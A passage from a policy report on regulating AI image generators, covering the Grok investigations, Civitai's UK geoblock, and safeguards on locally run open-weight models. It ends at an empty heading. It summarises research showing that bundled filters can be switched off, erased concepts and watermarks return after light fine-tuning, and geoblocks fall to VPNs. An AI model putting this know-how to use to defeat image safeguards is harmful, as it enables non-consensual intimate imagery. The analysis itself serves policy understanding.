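- If the user then posts that picture on X, X's duties begin at that point. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Act treats an AI-generated post in the same way as one that a person made.

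Part 5's age-check rules would apply to a pornographic picture made in the stand-alone chatbot, but they protect children who might see the picture, not the person in it. In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over its age checks, and said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by stand-alone Grok. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering how they had used personal data to develop and deploy Grok.

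Ofcom's focus on sharing also limits how much X's geoblock can help it in this case. X's duties concern illegal content that people in the UK may encounter on the service, but the geoblock applies only to people who appear to be in Britain when they try to make a picture. Somebody in another country can still make a picture legally and post it on X, where people in Britain can see it. X then has to find the picture and remove it or hide it from British viewers. X has the same duty when someone in Leeds uses a VPN to make an illegal picture that is then posted, even if X could not have known where that person was.

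### Where the investigations stood in December 2026

Ofcom's investigation continued after X introduced its geoblock. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but said it would keep investigating what had gone wrong. The case was still open nearly eleven months later. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records no finding that X broke the law, and Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

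Ofcom narrowed the case in October. Its investigators had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not completed an age check could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without ruling on them. The rest of the case concerns illegal content, including how X assessed the risk of it, how easily users could report it and what X did with their reports.

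Ofcom has not published a view on whether X's geoblock was good enough. It addressed the principle most clearly when it opened the case, writing that the Act "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see" and that platforms have ways to protect people in the UK while users elsewhere go on seeing the same content. The notes to that announcement list, among the results of Ofcom's earlier enforcement, that some high-risk sites were no longer available to UK IP addresses. Ofcom therefore accepts rules that differ by country and has counted blocks based on IP addresses as progress, but neither comment deals with users who hide their location.

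The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including the spread of manipulated sexual images, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok features that critically affect those risks. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), these failures, if proven, would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act.

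The European Commission had taken note of X's extra measures earlier in January, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). But the Commission's announcement of the case, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), does not mention geoblocking. Although a geoblock could count as evidence that X later reduced a risk, it could not make up for a missing assessment, which X had to complete before launching the features.

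Vergnolle argues that X neglected its risk assessments. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might reply that Grok is a separate service. The Commission has not yet ruled on this point.

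On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle treated the Commission's case as undecided. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images had begun to apply the day before under a separate law, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. The Commission's earlier case against X suggests that a wait this long is normal. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million, for misleading verification badges, poor transparency about advertising and restrictions on researchers' access to data.

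## Why did AI model-sharing sites block the UK, and what did the blocks change?

Civitai blocked the entire United Kingdom almost six months before X used a geoblock to withhold one kind of picture. Civitai is both a model hub, where people share fine-tunes and the pictures they make with them, and a hosted service with its own image generator. Its block began at 12:59 am British Summer Time on 25 July 2025 (11:59 pm UTC on 24 July), the day the children's safety duties in the Online Safety Act took effect.

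*Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a Slashdot post by the user Shakes Fist, reproduces the company's announcement in full. Civitai said the law would require it to carry out two risk assessments, keep compliance records, check users' ages and moderate more strictly. It said it could not afford the lawyers and moderators it would need, and that a mistake could bring a large fine and criminal liability for its directors and managers. It also did not expect to go unnoticed, because it had already met the Home Office several times to defend its AI-generated content.

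British visitors saw a shorter explanation, in a notice reproduced in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. In it, Civitai blames "biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments, and personal liability for staff" and asks UK citizens to write to their Member of Parliament.

### Why the Act covers a model hub

Civitai falls under the Act because it is a user-to-user service, where people see what others post. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's changelog from August to November 2026, mentions image galleries, comments, model reviews, articles and chat. The Act applies even though software produced most of the pictures, as it does with Grok's public replies.

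The age-check duty applies to Civitai because it hosts adult images, some of which it rates X or XXX. The duty covers all platforms that host pornography, according to Antoniou's *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). Small companies are not exempt, as Ofcom applies the requirement to risky sites "large and small" in *Online age checks now in force* (2025).

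It is less clear whether a model file is itself regulated content. The Act covers file-sharing services and defines content to include data of any description, which on its face covers a file that one user uploads and another downloads. But its safety duties concern illegal material and material that harms children, and a file of weights contains only numbers. Neither Ofcom nor any lawyer seems to have said publicly whether a fine-tune counts. Commentary on AI and the Act has paid more attention to chatbots, which *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) calls a blind spot in the law.

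Civitai did not need an answer to this question, because its images and comments brought it under the Act anyway. The answer would matter more to a hub that offered only files. At least one file host's operator decided not to take the risk. According to Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, repo.or.cz, which hosts program code for the public, began blocking UK users on 29 July 2025. The block is evidence of operators' caution, but it doesn't establish what the law requires of them.

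### How Civitai's reasons compare with the law

Most of Civitai's reasons have a basis in the Act. The table compares them with the government's explainer, *Online Safety Act*; two law firms' summaries, Kingsley Napley's *New Child Safety Duties Under the Online Safety Act* (2025) and Jenner & Block's *A New Era in Online Safety*; and Ofcom's rule on age checks.

| Civitai's reason | What the law requires or allows | How well they match |
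|---|---|---|
| Two risk assessments, on illegal content and on children's access | Both of these, plus an assessment of the risks to children if children are likely to use the service | Civitai's count may be too low |
| "Biometric" age checks | "Highly effective" age checks on sites that allow pornography | The duty is real, but the standard concerns how well a check works, not whether it uses biometrics |
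| More moderation | Steps to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content | Good |
| Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue | The same maximum | Good |
| Criminal liability for directors and designated managers | Criminal liability for directors over certain failures | Good, although the notice to visitors widened this to "staff" |

The timing suggests that the age checks mattered most. Ofcom could enforce its first codes from March 2025, and services had until 16 April to assess whether children were likely to use them. Civitai stayed open to British users past both dates and blocked them when the age checks became compulsory.

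Civitai appears to have been wrong to cite a £1.05 million fine on OnlyFans in March 2025 as proof that Ofcom was already using the Act's penalties. Ofcom has to issue a provisional notice before it can fine a company under the Act, and the first went to the message board 4chan, according to Linklaters' *The Online Safety Act 2023*. If so, Ofcom must have fined OnlyFans under another law. Ofcom (2025) announced in October that it had fined 4chan £20,000.

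The company also warned that Ofcom's first contact with a site could be a formal breach notice, but Ofcom does not always start that way. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom opened an enforcement programme for adult and messaging services in September 2026 and had engaged with 25 services it considered high-risk by the time it announced the first investigations. Several of them had begun using a system that recognises known intimate images, and several others had blocked UK users.

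The cost argument is plausible but hard to weigh. Civitai estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. It also said it would need a full-time legal team and more moderators, which would cost far more. Ofcom says its approach is flexible enough for services to take proportionate steps.

Civitai's finances were under strain for another reason, which its announcement didn't mention. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the company had lost its credit card processor two months earlier. Civitai is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but a business that has just lost its card payments has less to spend on lawyers and more reason to leave a market where it needs them.

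### Did other sites do the same?

JanitorAI, a site where people create and talk to chatbots, also decided to block the UK that week and later reversed the decision. Its operator admitted misreading the Act as a set of moderation rules. In a blog post quoted in JikGuard's *Some game firms are struggling*, he called it "a complete regulatory framework that assumes every platform is a tech giant". airhangerf15's *JanitorAI Blocks UK Access Due to UK's Online Safety Act* gave the planned start date as 24 July 2025. JanitorAI's *FAQ* (2025), updated on 5 August, confirms that the company had blocked UK IP addresses because it had no age checks.

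JanitorAI then built age checks. Its *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK* announced a one-time check for users in Australia and Brazil from 24 April 2026 and in the UK from 15 June. The block therefore seems to have ended after nearly eleven months. Three countries now required age checks, and JanitorAI could serve all three with one system, which may explain why a cost that looked too high in 2025 became acceptable in 2026.

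The new age check still depends on the IP address, so people can use a VPN to get round it as easily as they got round the block. But British adults who are willing to prove their age now have a lawful way in, which the block didn't give them, so they have less reason to use a VPN.

Some operators with similar worries decided against a geoblock. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a statement from the operator of a hobby site, who had cancelled a planned UK block after concluding that the risk was low enough to wait for a direct threat from the regulator. According to the statement, the law is 250 pages long and Ofcom's guidance is more than 3,000. Civitai's announcement four months later used almost the same figures and similar wording, so the two may share a source. A small site wouldn't have to apply all 3,000 pages, because some of the guidance covers search engines and other kinds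 of service.

Hugging Face does not appear to have blocked British users or explained publicly how it complies with the Act. Its users also upload and discuss files, so the Act's user-to-user definition seems to cover it. If it hosts less pornography than Civitai, it has less need for age checks, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two hubs' duties. No other large hub appears to have announced a response to the Act.

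Civitai's own block was probably still in place in December 2026. The company promised in 2025 to reassess if the regulatory climate changed, but it does not seem to have announced a return to the UK since. Its changelog for the three months to 20 November 2026 does not mention one either, although it lists changes as small as a chat bug fix. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because the changelog starts in August 2026 and the block could have ended earlier.

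Civitai now runs two versions of its site, and the one at civitai.com does not serve mature content. It could in principle readmit British users to that version alone. This would remove much of the need for age checks on pornography, but Civitai would still have duties concerning illegal content.

### What does a hub's block stop?

The block most clearly affects Civitai's generator, which people with a British address cannot use, whatever they want to draw. They have also missed new features, such as one introduced in September 2026 that lets paying members load almost any compatible model from Civitai's library into the generator. This gives people without a powerful graphics card access to thousands of fine-tunes. Blocked users can still run models at home if they have suitable hardware, but otherwise they need another hosted service.

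The block also stops new downloads through a web browser from British IP addresses, but it may not stop automated downloads. Image software often fetches models through a programming interface (API), which lets one program request files from another, and Civitai has a public API. A geoblock covers these requests only if the operator applies it to the API and the file servers as well as the web pages. Civitai wrote that British users would lose access to the site and see a message when they visited, but it didn't mention the API.

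Some people also run image software on rented computers in data centres. If the computer is in Germany, its requests come from a German address, even if the customer lives in Leeds and isn't trying to evade the block. A German customer who rents a computer in London is blocked.

Files that people downloaded before 25 July 2025 still work. Civitai announced the block in advance, so British users had time to save what they wanted, and some may have downloaded more than usual.

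The block has no effect on copies hosted by other sites. An uploader can post the same fine-tune in several places, and a hub can police duplicates only on its own pages. In October 2026 Civitai began to refuse any file already live under another creator's name, but it checks uploads only against its own library. Not every British user went looking for copies, though. In *Civitai exits the UK*, a forum post written before the block, Rawlins expected to fall back on mainstream models, which he considered good but less quirky.

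Blocking a whole country can also harm people the block might seem to protect. Someone in Britain who suspects that Civitai hosts sexual pictures of them, or a model fine-tuned on their face, can no longer open the site to check, or report the material there. Users in other countries can still download it.

The block's practical effect is unknown because neither Civitai nor any outside firm appears to have published figures on British visits or downloads before and after it. Shakes Fist mentions a petition with more than 17,000 signatures, but signers need not have used the site. Civitai could roughly estimate the effect from its own records by counting how many accounts that signed in from Britain in early July 2025 came back the next month from a foreign IP address and how many never returned.

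### Payment companies changed the rules for everyone

Civitai changed its content rules worldwide before it blocked the UK, largely because of its card payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported a ban on content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find.

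Despite these concessions, Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May 2025, after which users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, or start new memberships. The same month, it banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

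Civitai had lost a supplier before. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML, a cloud computing company, ended its contract with Civitai after a 404 Media investigation found that people were using the platform to make images that "could be categorized as child pornography". A geoblock may not satisfy suppliers like these. A card company that objects to a type of content doesn't want to do business with a site that sells it, wherever the customers live, so Civitai could not have satisfied its processor by blocking one country.

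The bans therefore applied to far more people than the British block. 404 Media put Civitai's users in the millions, only some of them British. But each British user lost more, because the block removed the whole site, including landscapes and cartoon characters, while the bans removed a few categories that many users had never wanted. Nobody has published a count of the people who used the banned material.

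The ban on depicting real people was also harder to avoid than the geoblock. If Civitai removes a fine-tune, a VPN doesn't help, because the file is gone for visitors from every country. Like X's worldwide limit on editing, the ban protects the person depicted wherever the user is. But neither the ban nor the geoblock affects copies on users' disks or on other sites.

A ban works only as far as the site enforces it. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reported, citing MIT Technology Review, that requests for deepfakes and the responses to them were still available on Civitai about nine months after the ban. The article also describes a study of such requests by Stanford and Indiana University researchers, but they finished collecting data before the ban, so their results cannot show how much the ban reduced demand.

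The UK block could also add only limited protection for people whose likenesses are misused, because Civitai had officially banned models of real people about two months earlier. Among those models, the block could affect access only to ones Civitai had failed to remove, and only for users who appeared to be in Britain.

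## Which rules survive when an image model runs on the user's own computer?

Civitai's block did not affect the models that British users had already saved. Someone in Leeds with such a file can still generate images offline, because everything the software needs is on the disk. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) note in *Deepfakes on Demand* that the developer has no oversight of such use. A region-specific output rule depends on that oversight. Without it, a developer can influence the user only through what it trained into the weights, what it packaged with them and the licence.

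### What the provider loses

A hosted service combines several controls, and local use takes each of them out of the provider's hands.

| Control | What a hosted service does with it | What happens in local use |
|---|---|---|
| Location lookup | Reads the IP address on each request and picks that country's rule | No request leaves the computer, so there is no address to look up |
| Account checks | Tie requests to an age, a payment card or a phone number | Nobody has to sign in to open a file |
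| Output filter | Checks prompts and pictures on the provider's computers | Runs only if the user's software includes it and the user leaves it on |
| Logs | Record which account asked for what | Any record stays on the user's disk |
| Suspension | Shuts out people who keep asking for forbidden pictures | The provider has nothing to switch off |

According to *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta's help page for Llama developers, the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces unless they send that material to Meta or publish it.

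Any safeguard that remains on a local model is also weaker, because no provider can log the user's attempts or suspend the account. Image models start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a safeguard often makes a forbidden picture less likely without ruling it out. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If a safeguard cuts *r* from 50% to 10%, a user who wants a 95% chance of success needs 29 attempts instead of 5. A hosted service can log the failed attempts and suspend the account long before the 29th. On the user's own computer, the extra attempts only take more time. Early versions of Stable Diffusion make a picture in seconds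 on a graphics card and in minutes on an ordinary processor.

Hardware requirements exclude some people, but fewer than it might seem. The smaller FLUX.2 klein model runs on a consumer graphics card. Hawkins and colleagues report that the most common kind of further training can take about 15 minutes on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. People whose computers cannot run a larger model can use a company that hosts open-weight models. That company receives their IP addresses, so it could apply a country's rule.

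### Are hosted models stricter?

A hosted service can refuse a request, but some rarely do. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested image models with a planned 14,250 requests for hateful pictures in which cats, pigs and other characters stood in for ethnic or religious groups. It used the providers' official interfaces for the commercial models and hosting companies for the open-weight ones. When the request was a written description, the four open-weight models produced a picture 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. But three other commercial models, two of Google's Gemini models and Seedream 5.0, produced pictures for about 98% of the requests.

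These requests were unusually hard to catch because safety software is usually designed to detect human subjects, so the same services may refuse far more requests for nude pictures of real people. Still, a country loses little protection when users switch to local models if the hosted service was not refusing their requests anyway.

The same test roughly shows how well open-weight models follow instructions. Human annotators counted a picture as hateful only if they could recognise the hateful meaning from the picture itself. When models worked from written descriptions, annotators recognised it in 98% to 99% of the open-weight models' pictures and nearly all of the hosted models'. When models edited existing pictures, the gap was wider, with 81% to 88% for open-weight models and 90% to 94% for hosted ones. These figures do not measure realism or beauty, and some models may have toned scenes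 down. But they suggest that a user who leaves a hosted service loses little accuracy when generating a picture from a description and somewhat more when editing a photograph. Editing is the greater risk for most private individuals, as in the Grok case.

### The filter that comes with the file

Developers can publish an output filter with a model's weights, as they did with Stable Diffusion. On a hosted service, the filter checks each picture on the provider's computers, and the user receives only those that pass. On a home computer, the unfiltered picture is already on the user's machine before the filter runs. The model also works without the filter, so the user can choose whether to run it. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, concludes that users of open-source software can easily disable such filters.

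A bundled filter helps people who want one. It can spare a user an unwanted nude, and a school or a British app developer could keep it and add stricter settings. It does not stop someone who set up the model at home to make pictures that the filter would block.

### What can stay inside the weights?

A restriction built into the model's weights works without a separate program or a connection to the developer. The developer can leave a concept out of the training data or train the finished model to suppress it. The developer can also build in a watermark, which does not stop anyone from making an image but may help identify where the image came from.

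Leaving a concept out of the training data can work because a model learns to draw things from captioned examples. But image models also combine what they have learned. A model that has seen horses and astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen that scene. To prevent a forbidden combination, a developer therefore has to remove at least one of the concepts in it, even though each may be harmless by itself. For non-consensual intimate images, those concepts are recognisable people and nudity. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed people from the training data and then could not get it to draw people at all. This protects thoroughly against such images, but few customers would want a model that can't draw people.

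Narrower filtering has worked less well. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the pictures that a classifier had rated most likely to be explicit, but researchers later found that it could still produce explicit images. Creţu and colleagues studied a proposal to remove pictures of children instead, so that a model cannot combine them with adult sexual content. They tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding such pictures, and the best caught 94%. In a training set of billions of images, the 6% of children's pictures that it missed would number in the millions.

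For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers then used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and trained models from scratch with and without the filtering. The filtered models still had a high probability of producing an image of a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. A modest amount of further training removed most of the remaining difference. Further training could restore the concept even when the filtering was perfect. The researchers conclude that current filtering of this kind gives limited protection to models that stay on a provider's computers and none to open-weight models.

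Work on language models is more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, making them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. The two results may be compatible. A missing visual concept is often close to things the model can already draw, so a few examples may supply it, whereas missing technical knowledge has to come from a large amount of text. If so, the language result gives little reason to expect filtering to work for pictures of people, because an image model that can draw bodies and faces already has most of what it needs.

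Suppressing a concept in a trained model costs much less than training a new model, and a developer can do it when a law changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one method based on the noise predictions that steer an image model. The developer retrains the model so that, when a prompt contains the unwanted concept, the model makes the prediction it would have made for a different concept. A related method maps the unwanted concept to a broader category, so that a request for a particular breed of dog, for example, produces a generic dog.

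A model retrained to erase a concept may keep most of what it used to draw it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested two well-known erasure methods on everyday objects and found that the erased objects returned in high visual quality after light further training. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reversed the erasure produced by leading methods. It proposes a replacement that resisted the same attack better but might not resist others.

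A suppressed concept can come back even without further training. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) traces this to the random noise from which every picture starts. Standard methods suppress the concept for some starting points but miss others, so a model can pass a safety test that uses one fixed starting point and fail with another. The paper proposes concentrating the retraining on the starting points that still produce the concept. Developers therefore need to test many starting points to learn much about what a local user could produce, because that user can generate as many pictures as they like.

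Watermarks have a similar weakness. A hosted service can add a hidden statistical pattern while the model is producing its output. A person who has downloaded a model controls that process, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains for text models. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of other text, the paper's method identified 70% of the model's output after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500. The best rival methods identified 48% and 23%. Every watermark tested in *OpenStamp* (2026) also weakened as training continued.

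Users can remove a watermark without meaning to hide anything. People who run open-weight models often merge two of them to combine their strengths, and Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, report that merging largely removes watermarks from text models. They made their own watermark last longer by simulating merges during training. There seem to be no comparable durability tests for image models. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) criticises some existing methods for image models that put the watermark in the decoder, the part that expands the compressed picture at the end, because they are only loosely tied to the process that creates the image.

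European regulators have become less insistent on such marks. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the final code, published in June 2026, softened the requirements for marking at the level of the model. The duty to mark AI-generated content began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. If a developer met that duty by encoding marks in the weights, images made outside the EU, in Texas for example, would carry the watermark too.

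### Why one file cannot follow two countries' laws

Creţu and colleagues describe a picture as the output of a model given two inputs, a prompt and starting noise. A country tag would be a third input, and a local user would supply it along with the prompt. One file could therefore be strict in Britain and permissive in the United States only if users gave their real country. The weights would also have to contain everything needed to draw the pictures permitted in the United States, so the British copy would contain it too. The developer could only train the model not to use that ability in Britain, and the evidence on suppressed concepts suggests that such training is easy to undo. To make the British restriction firmer, the developer would have to remove the ability from the model, and American users would then lose it too.

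Removing a concept from an image model also makes the model worse for people with no interest in forbidden pictures. When Creţu and colleagues removed children from the training data, the model became less likely to produce a playground when prompted for one, and less likely to produce a young woman when prompted for a woman or a mother. A developer who removed a concept to satisfy one country would impose side effects like these on users everywhere.

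Developers could publish separate national versions of a model, such as a strict file for Britain and a permissive one for the United States. A British company that builds a photo app could then choose the strict file and rely less on its own filters. But someone who wants a forbidden picture would choose the American file, and only a model hub's geoblock would be there to stop them. To follow the law closely, a developer would also need separate files for England and Scotland and for many American states.

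A more ambitious approach is to use signed location data instead of relying on users to say where they are. A tamper-resistant chip in the computer would determine its location and add a digital signature, which proves that the data came from that chip and has not been altered. The model would generate an image only after receiving validly signed data that places the computer in a permitted country.

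The signature protects the message, but something still has to enforce the check. If the user's own software does the checking, the user can replace that software, just as they can replace a bundled filter. The developer could instead encrypt the weights so that only the protected chip can read them. That might work, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because people could not inspect it, train it further or run it on any suitable hardware they had. It would be closer to a hosted service that runs on the user's computer. If a decrypted copy of the weights leaked, anyone who obtained it could also run the model without the protected chip.

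The chip also needs a trustworthy source for its location. Satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, and people can fake its signals. Response time is harder to fake. If a chip returns a signed reply to a server in London within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most about 300 kilometres from that server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. But this check requires a connection to a server, so the model would no longer be working offline. It also locates only the chip, so someone in Leeds could rent a computer in New York, and its chip would correctly report New York.

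### When a country's norms travel with the model

Open-weight models from China carry rules made for that country to users abroad. The best evidence concerns language models and models that describe pictures, since nobody appears to have published a comparable study of image generators' refusals of political requests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model with open weights and also offers it through its own app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes two layers of censorship. In the app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A person who downloads the weights avoids those filters but still gets whatever political behaviour DeepSeek trained into the model. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*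 by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), an earlier study, *R1dacted* (2025), showed that the censorship is in R1's weights and not just in the online service.

The strength of this inherited behaviour varies, even between models from one company. *R1dacted* tested DeepSeek-V3, a related open-weight model, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 gave a censored response to about 13% of them. Nearly all of these responses were stock replies favourable to China that did not properly answer the question, and only 48 were outright refusals.

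Yang and colleagues tested how nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, describe politically sensitive photographs. Across 21,708 trials in Chinese and English, two other AI models judged whether each response advanced the Chinese government's account of events. A response might, for instance, call the photograph of the man in front of the tanks in Beijing "a military parade". The Chinese models framed things this way 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on the judge. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while this kind of framing rose. A user in Britain who runs the newest of these at home may therefore get a fluent answer shaped by Chinese state policy, without a refusal to alert them to it.

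Tests of this kind have to distinguish the model's refusals from those of the service that hosts it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 50 factual claims critical of China and found that some refusals came from the provider rather than the model. Running the weights locally avoids this problem because the provider's service is not involved.

The language of the prompt also matters, and is the closest thing to a country label that a local model normally receives. In November 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier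 to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures of 12% and 5% for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2% to 3% for American models. The Kimi and DeepSeek scores are not comparable because NIST expanded its set of questions between the two evaluations.

So one model file can behave differently for different groups of people, even if nobody intended it. Yang and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing in their tests, and the effect appeared in every model, including the two from outside China. It may come partly from the Chinese text in the training data. Image generators can also vary by language. Chu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 produced a picture for 77% of hateful requests in Chinese and 56% in English.

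Language would make a poor basis for a region-specific output rule. A Chinese speaker in Leeds would get the behaviour associated with Chinese, and an English speaker in Shanghai would avoid it. Britain and the United States share a language, so a model could not use it to tell their users apart. Anyone who can write in two languages, or use a translation program, could choose the language with the more permissive rule.

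Users abroad can remove the political restrictions trained into an open-weight model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, independent groups have changed R1's behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Access to a model's weights also lets users remove restrictions meant to protect the people in pictures.

### Licences that leave countries out

A developer who cannot confine a model to certain countries by technical means can try to do so through its licence. Licence clauses that exclude countries usually withhold the whole model rather than restrict particular kinds of picture, so they resemble a model hub's geoblock more than a rule about what images users may make.

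Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for its multimodal Llama models, which interpret pictures as well as text, from any individual "domiciled in" the European Union and any company based mainly there. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" when it first announced the restriction, but planned to release the models in Britain, which has similar data-protection laws.

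The clause depends on where people are based, regardless of where they use the model. A New Yorker visiting Paris can run Llama 4 on a laptop there, but a Parisian has no licence to run it, even on holiday in New York. Europeans may still use products that contain the models. According to Meta's help page, an American company can sell such products in the EU and have developers in its EU office work on them. An employee who lives in the EU can use a model for that company's work but not for a personal project. An IP lookup could not enforce these distinctions.

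Meta has enforced a simpler restriction at the point of download. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reported that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the models' Hugging Face pages carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. This barrier presumably relies on the visitor's apparent location, so it would block a licensed New Yorker visiting Paris and admit an unlicensed Parisian visiting New York. After the download, Meta has no technical means of checking who is using the file.

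Tencent (2025) wrote a broader exclusion into the licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an open-weight image generator that the Chinese company released in September of that year. The licence covers the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and any use in those places is "unlicensed and unauthorized". The exclusion depends on where the model is used, so somebody who downloads it in New York and flies to London with it has to stop using it on arrival. The ban also covers the model's output. On its face, a person may not display in London a picture that somebody else lawfully made in New York, even though Tencent elsewhere in the licence claims no rights in the pictures.

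Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion in the licence. It had used the same exclusion for other products, including a 3D model generator released in January (Tencent, 2025), which suggests that it wanted to avoid those countries' regulations generally rather than that it was worried about one kind of image.

Tencent's licence does not provide for any technical check on where the model runs. If a user breaks the terms, Tencent can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Any dispute goes to the courts of Hong Kong under Hong Kong law. Tencent would have to find out about the breach, which is hard when a private user publishes nothing, and decide that suing a hobbyist in Britain was worth the cost. A company that advertised a British service built on the model would be easier to find and more worthwhile to sue.

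The clauses do deter some people. In *Hunyuan License?*, a thread on a software forum, a user called Arunderan who lives in the EU asked about Tencent's video generator, which has the same exclusion. Arunderan did not know whether it was permissible to use the model, publish videos made with it or sell them, and wondered whether to avoid it. A territorial licence works best on careful users like Arunderan. The prospect of also breaching a contract is unlikely to stop someone prepared to commit a criminal offence by making an intimate image of a colleague.

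## What do shared fine-tunes add, and can they be contained?

A person who runs an image model at home can download a fine-tune instead of training one. People have posted many thousands of them, mostly as LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra parameters that change a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model hubs for image models advertised for purposes that the hubs prohibit or restrict, such as sexual content, gore or copyrighted characters. Of the 23,947 it found, 22,806 were adapters.

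### How a small file changes a large model

Most of an image model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. The software generates a picture by multiplying its data by one matrix after another. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W, so it produces a file as large as the original model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A. When the software loads the adapter, it uses W + BA in place of W.

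Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can add the two. But B and A together contain only 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. At the same ratio, an adapter for a model with four billion weights would have about 31 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the model takes up 8 gigabytes and the adapter about 63 megabytes, which a home broadband connection can download in seconds.

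The thin matrices limit how much an adapter can change the model, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. A limited change can still be enough for one person's face or one painter's style, because the base model can already draw faces and brushstrokes and the adapter only has to shift it towards particular ones.

An adapter works only with a base model, and its output may vary from one base model to another. An adapter that produces ordinary portraits of an actor can produce pornographic images of the actor when loaded with a model fine-tuned on pornography. A hub therefore can't tell from an adapter's sample pictures alone how people will use it.

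### What sharing changes

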